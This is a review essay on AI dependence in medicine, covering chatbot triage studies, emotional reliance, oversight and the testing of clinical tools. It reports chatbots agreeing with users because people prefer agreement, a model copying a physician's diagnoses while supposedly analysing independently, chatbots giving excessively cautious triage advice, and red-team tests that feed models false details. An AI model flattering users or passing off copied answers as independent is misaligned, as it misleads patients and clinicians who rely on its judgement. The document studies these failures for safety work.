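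Aviation has faced the same problem for decades. Ong and colleagues, some of whom work in flight safety at Lufthansa, describe an "automation paradox" in which automation erodes people's skill and awareness, making more automation necessary, which erodes them further. A senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who depended on the autopilot and the magenta course line on their displays and lacked the confidence to fly by hand.

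The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013 shows how dangerous such dependence can be. The pilots relied on the auto-throttle, which regulates engine thrust, to maintain the aircraft's speed, but they had unknowingly set it up incorrectly. They did not monitor the speed closely enough, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. Passengers died and many more people were injured. In the terms used for clinical errors, this was an omission, because the pilots missed the falling speed rather than following a wrong instruction.

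Airlines and regulators responded by making practice without automation part of the job. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots also write down figures such as altitude and remaining fuel at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan, which keeps them involved while the automation flies. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step or switch it off. For medicine, Ong and colleagues suggest a minimum amount of unaided practice, simulations in which the AI gives wrong advice, and unannounced breaks from AI to test whether staff can manage without it.

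Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with aviation has limits. Patients vary far more than aircraft of one type, which are nearly identical. Aviation also has central, well-funded safety bodies, while those in health care are more fragmented. A morning in a busy clinic is much harder to simulate realistically than a flight.

Practice without AI on real patients also raises an ethical problem if the AI improves their care. A patient who has a colonoscopy on a day without the software may have a higher chance of a missed adenoma so that the doctor can maintain their skills. How serious this is depends on how much the software helps, and the evidence on that conflicts. Several randomised trials have found higher detection rates with it, but Budzyń and his co-authors point out in their reply that many observational studies have found no benefit.

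## How patients and the public come to depend on chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot about a pain in her chest must decide which facts to give it and whether its answer is good enough to act on. In a clinic, a professional would make both decisions. Unlike a doctor, who can check a model's answer against his training and the patient in front of him, she can check it only against how she feels. If the model wrongly advises her to wait a few days, she may wait, and nobody will record the advice as an error.

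*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or a condition. Questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night.

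People looked up their symptoms long before chatbots existed. A web search returns pages that often conflict, while a chatbot combines the material into one coherent answer and adapts it to the details the user gives. Users value this, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, but it also hides disagreement between sources that might have made them cautious. Jialin Liu and Siru Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, point out that people without clinical expertise often cannot check such an answer, and that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. Users also learn little from experience about whether the advice was good, since most sore throats and headaches pass even after poor advice.

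### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people judge symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

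Between 21 August and 14 October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

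The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition almost every time. The models did so less often when a participant described the scenario to them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
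| Chose the right level of care when given the whole scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants themselves did much worse. In all three LLM groups, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). LLM users and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. Most of these answers were wrong, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

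Some users did not give the model all the relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out part of the scenario. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. In an ordinary consultation, the doctor asks about symptoms that the patient did not think worth mentioning.

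More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. In about 30% of cases or more, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant's answer did not include one. These were failures of underreliance, although participants had little basis for telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

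The models were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Common model tests would have missed these problems. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants scored below 20%. When LLMs played the patients in place of the human participants, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people found hard.

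The participants in the study by Bean and colleagues were not ill. They had a written description that contained the relevant facts, while a real patient has to notice which sensations matter. But a frightened patient has more reason to keep asking than someone paid £2.25 to take part. The models tested are also out of date. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) identifies Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the current free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but leave open whether users would benefit.

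One remedy is to have the model conduct the interview. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google with people who had real symptoms, as reported in *SymptomAI*. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. In one version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions, the user led the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either by asking follow-up questions or by requiring a minimum number of exchanges. An answer counted as accurate if the model's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported having received from a health professional. By this measure, these four versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Standard medical questions worked about as well as questions the model chose.

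Only 1,228 of the users reported a diagnosis, and the researchers could not verify those reports. More importantly, the accuracy figure is for the model's list, not the user's conclusion. The experiment therefore suggests a way to get more information into the model, but it does not show that people make better use of its output.

### Tests of advice on urgency

Choosing the right level of care, or triage, matters more to safety than naming the disease, because a person who goes to hospital with the wrong idea of their illness will still see a doctor. The most dangerous error is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

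OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 February, reports a test of its advice on how urgently patients should seek care. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 variants that changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to care. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

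In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. In clearly non-urgent cases, it recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by advising a scheduled appointment. In borderline cases, its recommendation changed more often when a friend or relative played down the symptoms (13.3% against 3.3%), though nearly all the changed recommendations were still clinically acceptable.

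The 51.6% figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness is progressing. In one asthma case, the chatbot noted a sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

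An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also told CNBC that it intends the tool for ongoing conversations in which users add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that real users leave out symptoms, so the chatbot would be unlikely to do better with them than with complete descriptions. The Oxford results support the claim that users leave out information, but a chatbot that asks good questions could recover some of it.

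*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the error came from the test itself. The original prompt required a letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. The researchers ran the same 60 descriptions through six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words and let the models answer in ordinary prose. It was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten descriptions with a letter.

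The models therefore still under-triaged when they answered in ordinary prose, contrary to what OpenAI's objection might lead one to expect. But every under-triaged prose answer recommended same-day care, which counted as an error because the correct advice was to go to the emergency department immediately. Many answers also made the next step depend on something the patient should check or report, and a single-message test cannot show what happens next. The 51.6% figure is thus a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails its users in an emergency, but better evidence that it can fail repeatedly on a common and dangerous illness.

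Tests of other chatbots have found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots through their public websites between 1 and 15 July 2026, using 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. Respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. The researchers asked every question twice, and the two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.

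*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in late March 2026. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%) and reported high confidence in all 23. Of the 786 errors at all levels of urgency, 763 were too cautious. Each test message contained every relevant fact and ran to about 560 words, which few people in a crisis would write.

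Excessive caution is usually the safer error, but it sends people to services that others need more. Users may also learn to ignore the advice. Someone whose chatbot recommends a doctor for every cold is less likely to take the recommendation seriously when they have pneumonia.

### What people gain

The value of a chatbot depends on what its user would have done without it. It may give worse advice than a nurse would by phone, but someone with no nurse to call may learn from it that her symptoms suggest a stroke and go to hospital. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health test, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. The Oxford study compared chatbots mainly with web searches by adults in the UK, so it provides little evidence about people who cannot easily reach a doctor or make sense of a medical website.

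Chatbots may also help people who do have a doctor. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China who already used generative AI. Twelve lived in rural areas and five had no formal schooling. Several used a chatbot to work out what to ask in a short appointment, and participants said they would follow their doctor if the chatbot disagreed. Seven endocrinologists then rated answers from four models and found them good on facts and lifestyle but weaker on medication. Chen and colleagues also noticed that polished text can be persuasive, which they call a "fluency illusion". The study can't show how many patients benefit, because its sample was too small and too favourable to AI from the start.

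*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a larger experiment on preparing for appointments, offered to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app. People who used a chatbot designed for this purpose were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated both kinds as similarly safe. Users answered the survey immediately after the conversation, so their answers cannot show whether the appointment went better.

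Breda and colleagues found that SymptomAI's diagnostic suggestions were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. This suggests that the chatbot could help people who cannot get a visit. The result does not show that it could replace a visit, because the clinicians could not examine the patients or ask their own questions.

### Emotional dependence

A person can depend on a chatbot emotionally whether or not its medical advice is accurate. She may know that it makes mistakes and still feel unable to get through an evening without it. Making the chatbot more accurate would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

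Suppose a man who lives alone starts telling a chatbot about his worries at work. A friend may be asleep or busy, but the chatbot replies immediately at any hour, so he turns to it first. It also tends to agree with him, because developers train models to give replies that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. If he is convinced that his colleagues despise him, he will find it more comforting to have the chatbot accept this than question it. If the chatbot also stores what he has told it, he doesn't have to explain himself again, and talking to someone new starts to seem like a lot of effort. Each conversation may help him at the time, but he gets less practice at seeking help elsewhere.

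Liu and Liu list this kind of attachment among the risks of health chatbots, along with the loss of continuous care from a professional. They call therapeutic-sounding language "deceptive empathy" when it creates a sense of alliance although the system has no professional accountability. They also cite case reports in which chatbots encouraged people to reduce psychiatric drugs abruptly, and lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm by adolescents. Such cases can reveal a danger, but not how common it is or what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

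Some recent studies offer indirect evidence about dependence. The Copilot analysis recorded when people asked about their emotional health, but the timing of a question does not show whether the person could do without the answer. Chen and colleagues' 21 participants rated chatbots 5.1 out of ten for psychological support and 9.1 for convenience. They found the replies to their anxiety robotic, so regular use does not always lead to attachment. But the participants had diabetes and mainly wanted information, so the result may not apply to a lonely teenager who wants company.

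Even a direct measure of dependence would not separate cause from effect. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they already were. Researchers who follow the same people for a year can see which came first, but a bereavement could increase both loneliness and use. An experiment that randomly assigned people a chatbot with or without memory would give stronger evidence of memory's effect, but its volunteers might differ from people who sought out a chatbot in distress and have used it every night since.

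This uncertainty was one subject of an online workshop on 29 January 2026. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a research centre that collaborates with WHO, organised it with WHO's support for more than 30 experts in AI, mental health, ethics and policy. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes particular concern about young people who seek emotional support from tools that nobody designed or tested for mental health. The workshop made three recommendations:

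- Governments, health systems and industry should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all generative AI, including products not intended for mental health.
- Those who assess and monitor AI should include its effects on mental health, from short-term clinical measures to long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.
- Developers of tools for mental health support should design them together with mental health experts and people who have experienced mental illness, including young people, and adapt them to users' language and culture.

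The first recommendation matters because a company could otherwise avoid scrutiny by marketing its chatbot as a general assistant. One participant called for independent funding to test the effects covered by the second. HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) attributes the recommendations to WHO in its headline, but they are the conclusions of a workshop, not formal WHO guidance. They rest on expert judgement, and the organisers acknowledge in Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* that the effectiveness of AI for mental health needs further study.

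### Oversight without a clinician

Liu and Liu cite OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. No company could have a clinician approve every answer, or even watch every conversation. People can still set limits on a chatbot beforehand, have it refer some users to human help, and review samples of its conversations.

A company can limit use by having the chatbot decline certain requests or answer them only in part. Tests of urgency help show where to set these limits. Xiao and colleagues conclude that chatbots should not decide alone on emergency triage or on changes to a patient's medication or oxygen supply. They did not test whether such limits reduce harm, and a refusal could leave a person with no other source of advice worse off. A disclaimer is a weaker limit. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment,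 but Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will use it to decide on care anyway. A company's limits also do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

There is more direct evidence on referral to emergency or human help, and some of it is discouraging. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a US crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk. A company can detect a fault like this by repeating the test after every update, and then correct it. But the test shows only whether the banner appears. To judge whether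 referral works, researchers would have to find out how many people call, whether someone answers, and what happens to the callers afterwards.

Clinicians can also review a sample of real conversations. Bean and colleagues read only 30 and found where information was lost. In the SymptomAI study, three physicians spent more than 250 hours on conversations from 517 people, which shows that review is feasible in research with people who have consented. Rare failures are harder to find. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a missed emergency, reviewers who read 500 at random have about a 61% chance of seeing none. They would do better to sample more heavily from conversations that mention symptoms or risks such as chest pain or self-harm, and to keep a smaller random sample for failures that nobody thought to look for.

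Such review intrudes on conversations that people may believe are confidential. Liu and Liu note that the main US law on the privacy of health records does not cover many consumer chatbots, and that removing names protects people less when a company can link their conversations with other data. A company could reduce the risk by asking for consent, removing identifying details before anyone reads the text, restricting who may read it, and deleting the copies afterwards. But these safeguards also make review less effective at keeping users safe, because reviewers cannot warn a user they cannot identify, and the people who refuse consent may be those with the most sensitive problems.

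Age protections might include checking a user's age, switching off memory for minors, or involving a parent when a conversation suggests danger. The studies of advice described above do not show whether these measures work. Bean and colleagues recruited only adults, and Ramaswamy and colleagues varied race and sex within each case but not age. A strict age check would require many adults to identify themselves before asking an intimate question. It might also push teenagers towards a product with weaker protections, so an evaluation should follow the young people a service turns away as well as those it admits.

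Outside testing has already found faults, including the erratic crisis banner. The researchers called their test, published almost seven weeks after launch, the first independent evaluation of ChatGPT Health. They suggest that regulators may need to require safety evaluation before release, as they do for medical devices. Liu and Liu propose risk-based certification and public reporting of harmful events. Neither team measured whether such requirements reduce harm.

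The reliability of an audit depends on its method and on the auditors' access to the model. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the form of the answer alone can change the error rate severalfold, so auditors should test more than one form and publish the conversations. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, which showed them only the model's name, so they could not rule out a change of model between their two rounds. Like clinics, outside auditors need a fixed version to test, and they need to be told of any change.

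## Oversight during design and before launch

A clinic that buys a tool can insist on seeing test results before any patient is exposed to it, which the first users of ChatGPT Health could not do. To use that power, the clinic has to decide beforehand what the tool is for and which results would be bad enough to stop the launch.

### Decisions before testing

A tool's stated purpose must be specific enough to test. "Supports diagnosis" is too vague. If the purpose is "Comments on the diagnosis and treatment plan for adults with a new complaint, after the clinician has written her notes", testers know which cases to collect. This wording also makes clear that the clinic has not approved the tool for children.

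Google's first study of its diagnostic chatbot with real patients limited who could use it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted by text with the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM-based system that interviews patients, before an urgent-care appointment in Boston between April and November 2025. The researchers excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, and pregnant patients because of the hospital's research rules. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat still got past the exclusions, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss. A clinic therefore has to enforce such limits during the conversation as well as at booking.

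The clinic also decides how much the tool may do by itself. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three levels of autonomy. A tool starts by flagging possible problems, may later make recommendations that a person reviews, and may finally take a few defined actions under supervision. It moves up only when evidence from its current level justifies the change. All three authors are affiliated with a health technology company, and they report no trial of the scheme.

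Someone must choose the information the model works from. If it receives a patient's whole record, it may base its comments on a drug she stopped taking three years ago, but if it receives too little, it may miss her allergy. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend a short summary that separates lasting facts, such as diagnoses and allergies, from recent events. They also recommend that the system remove outdated entries from the summary. The clinics should name a person to decide which guideline applies when national and local advice conflict, and to delete the old version of a local guideline when a dose changes.

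Average accuracy is a poor basis for approving a tool, because it counts an unnecessary blood test and a missed heart attack as one error each. Clinicians can instead list the errors that could kill or disable a patient and test for those separately. The number of test cases they need depends on the error rate they will tolerate. A tool that misses one emergency in 100 has a 74% chance of handling 30 emergency cases without a miss, and about a 5% chance of handling 300.

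The provider knows the tool best but has a financial interest in seeing it pass. The clinics' staff know the patients, but some may have argued for buying the tool. In the AMIE study, some doctors who supervised conversations also rated conversations for quality, but the researchers never let them rate ones they had supervised. The clinics could go further and give the final decision to someone who did not build or choose the tool.

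Brodeur and colleagues also set rules for stopping. A doctor watched each conversation live and had to interrupt if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the chat, or asked to stop, or if the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm. After the first ten patients, recruitment paused until hospital staff had reviewed all the data. A clinic needs a similar rule for the launch, such as not launching if the tool misses any emergency in the test set. It should write the rule down before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent months on a project can easily find reasons to discount a missed emergency.

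### Written cases and benchmark scores

Testing usually starts with cases written by experts, because they are inexpensive and harm nobody. The experts can include rare emergencies that a clinic might not see for years, and they can agree on the right answer in advance. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used six unpublished cases based on real patients, so the model could not have seen them in training. The researchers noticed that their system, built on GPT-4, could give different diagnoses for the same case. Testers should therefore run each case several times and record the worst answer as well as the usual one.

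A benchmark is a standard set of cases or questions on which developers compare models. A high score shows that a model can solve problems like those in the set. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a study, published in April 2026, in which Marc Succi and colleagues ran 21 LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and xAI three times each on 29 written cases. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses while information was still missing. Many benchmarks score only the final answer, but a clinician most needs the broad list early in a consultation, when a wrong guess can lead her to order the wrong tests.

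A written case also contains facts that somebody has already selected. In a consultation, the clinician has to find those facts and may not ask about the one that matters. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs may have an unfair advantage on written cases because their training text includes many such cases. The Oxford study also found that a high score does not mean users will benefit.

Confidence scores are not a reliable sign of these problems. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models gave the same confidence scores to patients unlike any in their training data as to textbook cases. A clinic that plans to have staff review only low-confidence answers should first check that the model gives wrong answers lower scores.

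### Attempts to provoke failure

Red teaming supplements ordinary cases, in which people use a tool as intended, by showing what happens when they use it in other ways or enter wrong information. Testers for the primary-care clinics might leave out a patient's age, paste in another patient's blood results, ask about a child, or insist that a dangerous dose is correct.

Medical Economics (2025) reported on a test in which researchers put false details into the prompts of several LLMs, as a typing error or misheard symptom might in practice. The models hallucinated in 66% of responses on average, and adding an instruction to be cautious reduced this only to 44%. Because the researchers designed the prompts to mislead the models, these figures do not measure how often the models hallucinate in normal use. Red teaming in general can find a weakness but cannot show how often patients will encounter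 it. If it finds no weakness, the testers may not have thought of the right prompts.

Developers can correct some of the weaknesses they find. Lange and colleagues designed a framework called BODHI to make models seek more context before answering. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, which does not name the models, BODHI raised the share of cases in which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. The team has tested it only on written cases. Corrections can also cause new faults. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that a model follows its instructions less reliably as developers add rules and exceptions to a single long prompt. The provider should therefore repeat all earlier tests after every correction, including those the tool had passed.

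Testing can also include the people who will use the tool. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, suggests using LLMs to write large numbers of realistic cases cheaply, so that hospitals can see how clinicians respond to AI before real use. The study used text instead of images, so its results may not apply to clinicians reading real images. Simulated patients need more caution than simulated records because they were a poor substitute for real people in the Oxford study.

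### Local records

Once a tool has passed these tests, the clinics can run it on the records of past patients. These records contain local abbreviations, contradictory drug lists and misfiled letters, which expert-written cases tend to leave out. If the tool handles them poorly, the clinics find out without putting patients at risk.

Records also include people who would not volunteer for a study. In the AMIE study, 51% of participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits in that period. The clinics can select records from older patients, or from patients who needed an interpreter, and compare the tool's errors across groups.

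The main difficulty in testing a tool on past patient records is keeping the answer out of the test. Suppose a patient came in with tiredness and a blood test two days later showed an underactive thyroid. If testers give the tool the completed record, it can simply read the diagnosis. They need to reconstruct what the clinician knew at the moment when the tool would have commented. Even then, the notes contain only what the clinician thought worth asking about and writing down. If she missed an important symptom, testers can't tell from the record that the tool missed it too. The recorded diagnosis may also be wrong, so reviewers should check what happened to the patient afterwards.

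### Silent evaluation

A silent evaluation runs on live cases with the output hidden, so it can reveal faults that old records do not, such as test results that arrive after the tool has commented or a system that slows down when many people use it. Live conditions also changed the plan in the AMIE study, which was not silent as a whole. After 50 conversations, long delays led the team to replace Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team expected only a minimal loss of performance, but the study's overall figures combine results from two models. A clinic that makes such a change should restart its count of test cases.

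One part of the AMIE study worked like a silent evaluation. AMIE wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers stored without showing it to the patient or the clinician. Three doctors compared each of 98 plans with the one the patient's clinician had made. They did not know which was which, and an LLM had put both into the same format to hide differences in style. Their ratings showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. A test of diagnostic accuracy would not have found this weakness. The clinicians had received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, so their plans were not fully independent of AMIE. With 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference in safety also does not show that the plans were equally safe.

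Silent evaluation has limits that more cases cannot remove. It does not work for a chatbot's conversation with a patient, because the patient has to see the questions to answer them. This is one reason a doctor had to watch AMIE's conversations live. Silent evaluation also does not test how clinicians respond to advice. The final diagnosis may take weeks to emerge, and the AMIE team waited eight weeks before checking the charts.

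Hiding the tool's output from treating clinicians can also create an ethical problem. If the tool flags a possible heart attack that the clinician has missed, a reviewer who reads the output a month later is too late to help. Before starting, the clinics need to decide whether someone will review the most urgent outputs the same day, and when that person must contact the treating clinician. Such contact interferes with the evaluation, but it is easier to defend than leaving a patient in danger.

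### Whose answer comes first

The interface affects how well clinicians can check a model's advice. They will consult the patient's record less often if it is behind three menus than if the relevant passage appears next to the advice. Designers can also require clinicians to commit to their own answer before seeing the model's, which makes them more likely to notice what the model has left out.

Everett and colleagues studied the timing of AI advice with 70 US physicians between 16 December 2024 and 24 January 2025. They customised a version of GPT-4 with a long prompt. One group of physicians saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as Google or a medical reference site, then entered their answers into the system and received its analysis. The system was also designed to produce a table comparing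 the two sets of diagnoses and criticising each one. The physicians then kept or changed their answers. Each had an hour for up to six cases.

| | Physicians | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| Physician first, then model | the same 43 | 146 | 82% |
| Model first, then physician | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| Model alone | none | 30 | 87% |

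Physicians scored 9.9 percentage points above the conventional baseline when the model answered first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points above it when they answered first (4.0 to 9.6). The 3.0-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

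This does not show that giving the model's advice first is safer. The researchers did not plant any errors in the advice, and the model alone scored higher than physicians without it. An interface that makes physicians defer more will therefore tend to raise their scores, though the same deference could lower them with a worse model or harder cases. To compare the two orders properly, researchers would have to include wrong advice in both groups and report RAIR and RSR for each. Physicians who commit to an answer before seeing the advice may be less willing to change it, whether it is right or wrong.

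The benefit is also uncertain because the baseline is the same physicians' first answers, given before they saw the model's analysis. Some of their 6.8-point gain may have come from thinking about the case again. After they saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Other research is mixed on whether physicians should see AI advice before making their own assessment. Everett and colleagues cite radiology studies in which readers anchored on AI findings that they saw first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. These findings can both be true because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. Committing to an answer first does not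 prevent every error, since the physicians in Chanda's study did so and still changed some right answers to wrong ones.

Everett and colleagues also found that when the physician went first, the model sometimes copied from her answer, which it could see even though it was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first and in 3% when the model had. A physician who mistakes this agreement for an independent second opinion may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The provider can prevent this by sending the model only the case and showing the physician its answer after she has committed to her own.

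The software also has to ensure that physicians answer first. Six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to do so did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in a case without their own answer. In 10% of the cases where the physician went first, the system failed to display the comparison table. Cases also took 57 seconds longer on average when the physician went first, although that difference was not statistically significant. For a doctor with 25 patients a day, the extra time would add up to about 24 minutes a day, so clinics might require a prior answer only for decisions where an error would be serious.

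### A warning cue from other models

An interface can also flag the advice that clinicians should check most carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted on 2 June 2026. An earlier trial by the same team in Lahore had shown that AI-trained physicians followed flawed advice. In the new trial, each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

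Both groups could open the same recommendations, but one group also saw two cues. A line at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below it, a number and a coloured light showed the average accuracy rating three LLMs had given that recommendation. AI Consult, a decision support tool used in Kenya, also has traffic-light alerts.

The registry record, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, lists the planned raters as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model that had supplied the advice. The light was red if the raters' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

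Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The comparison does not separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light. According to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registry record, the top diagnosis was worth up to 18 points and each plausible alternative was worth one, so physicians could raise their scores a lot by changing a few top diagnoses.

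The average does not show what physicians did when the light was wrong. A red light on correct advice may lead a physician to reject it or waste time checking it. A green light on wrong advice could do more harm, because the physician then has two apparent reasons to believe the advice. Sources that seemed to support a wrong answer had a similar effect in Chanda's study. The Lahore team made a false green unlikely by requiring complete confidence from all three models before showing a green light. A more likely failure is an orange light on dangerous advice, which looks the same as an orange light on advice that is almost certainly right.

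Three raters help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses one serious error in five. If they err independently, all three will miss the same error only once in 125. If they all fail on the same cases, they will miss one in five, the same as a single rater. LLMs learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Lange told Managed Healthcare Executive that clinicians who use AI to check AI end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them". The Lahore result is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since the cues helped on average. But people wrote the errors used there, and other models may spot those more easily than mistakes caused by gaps in their shared training.

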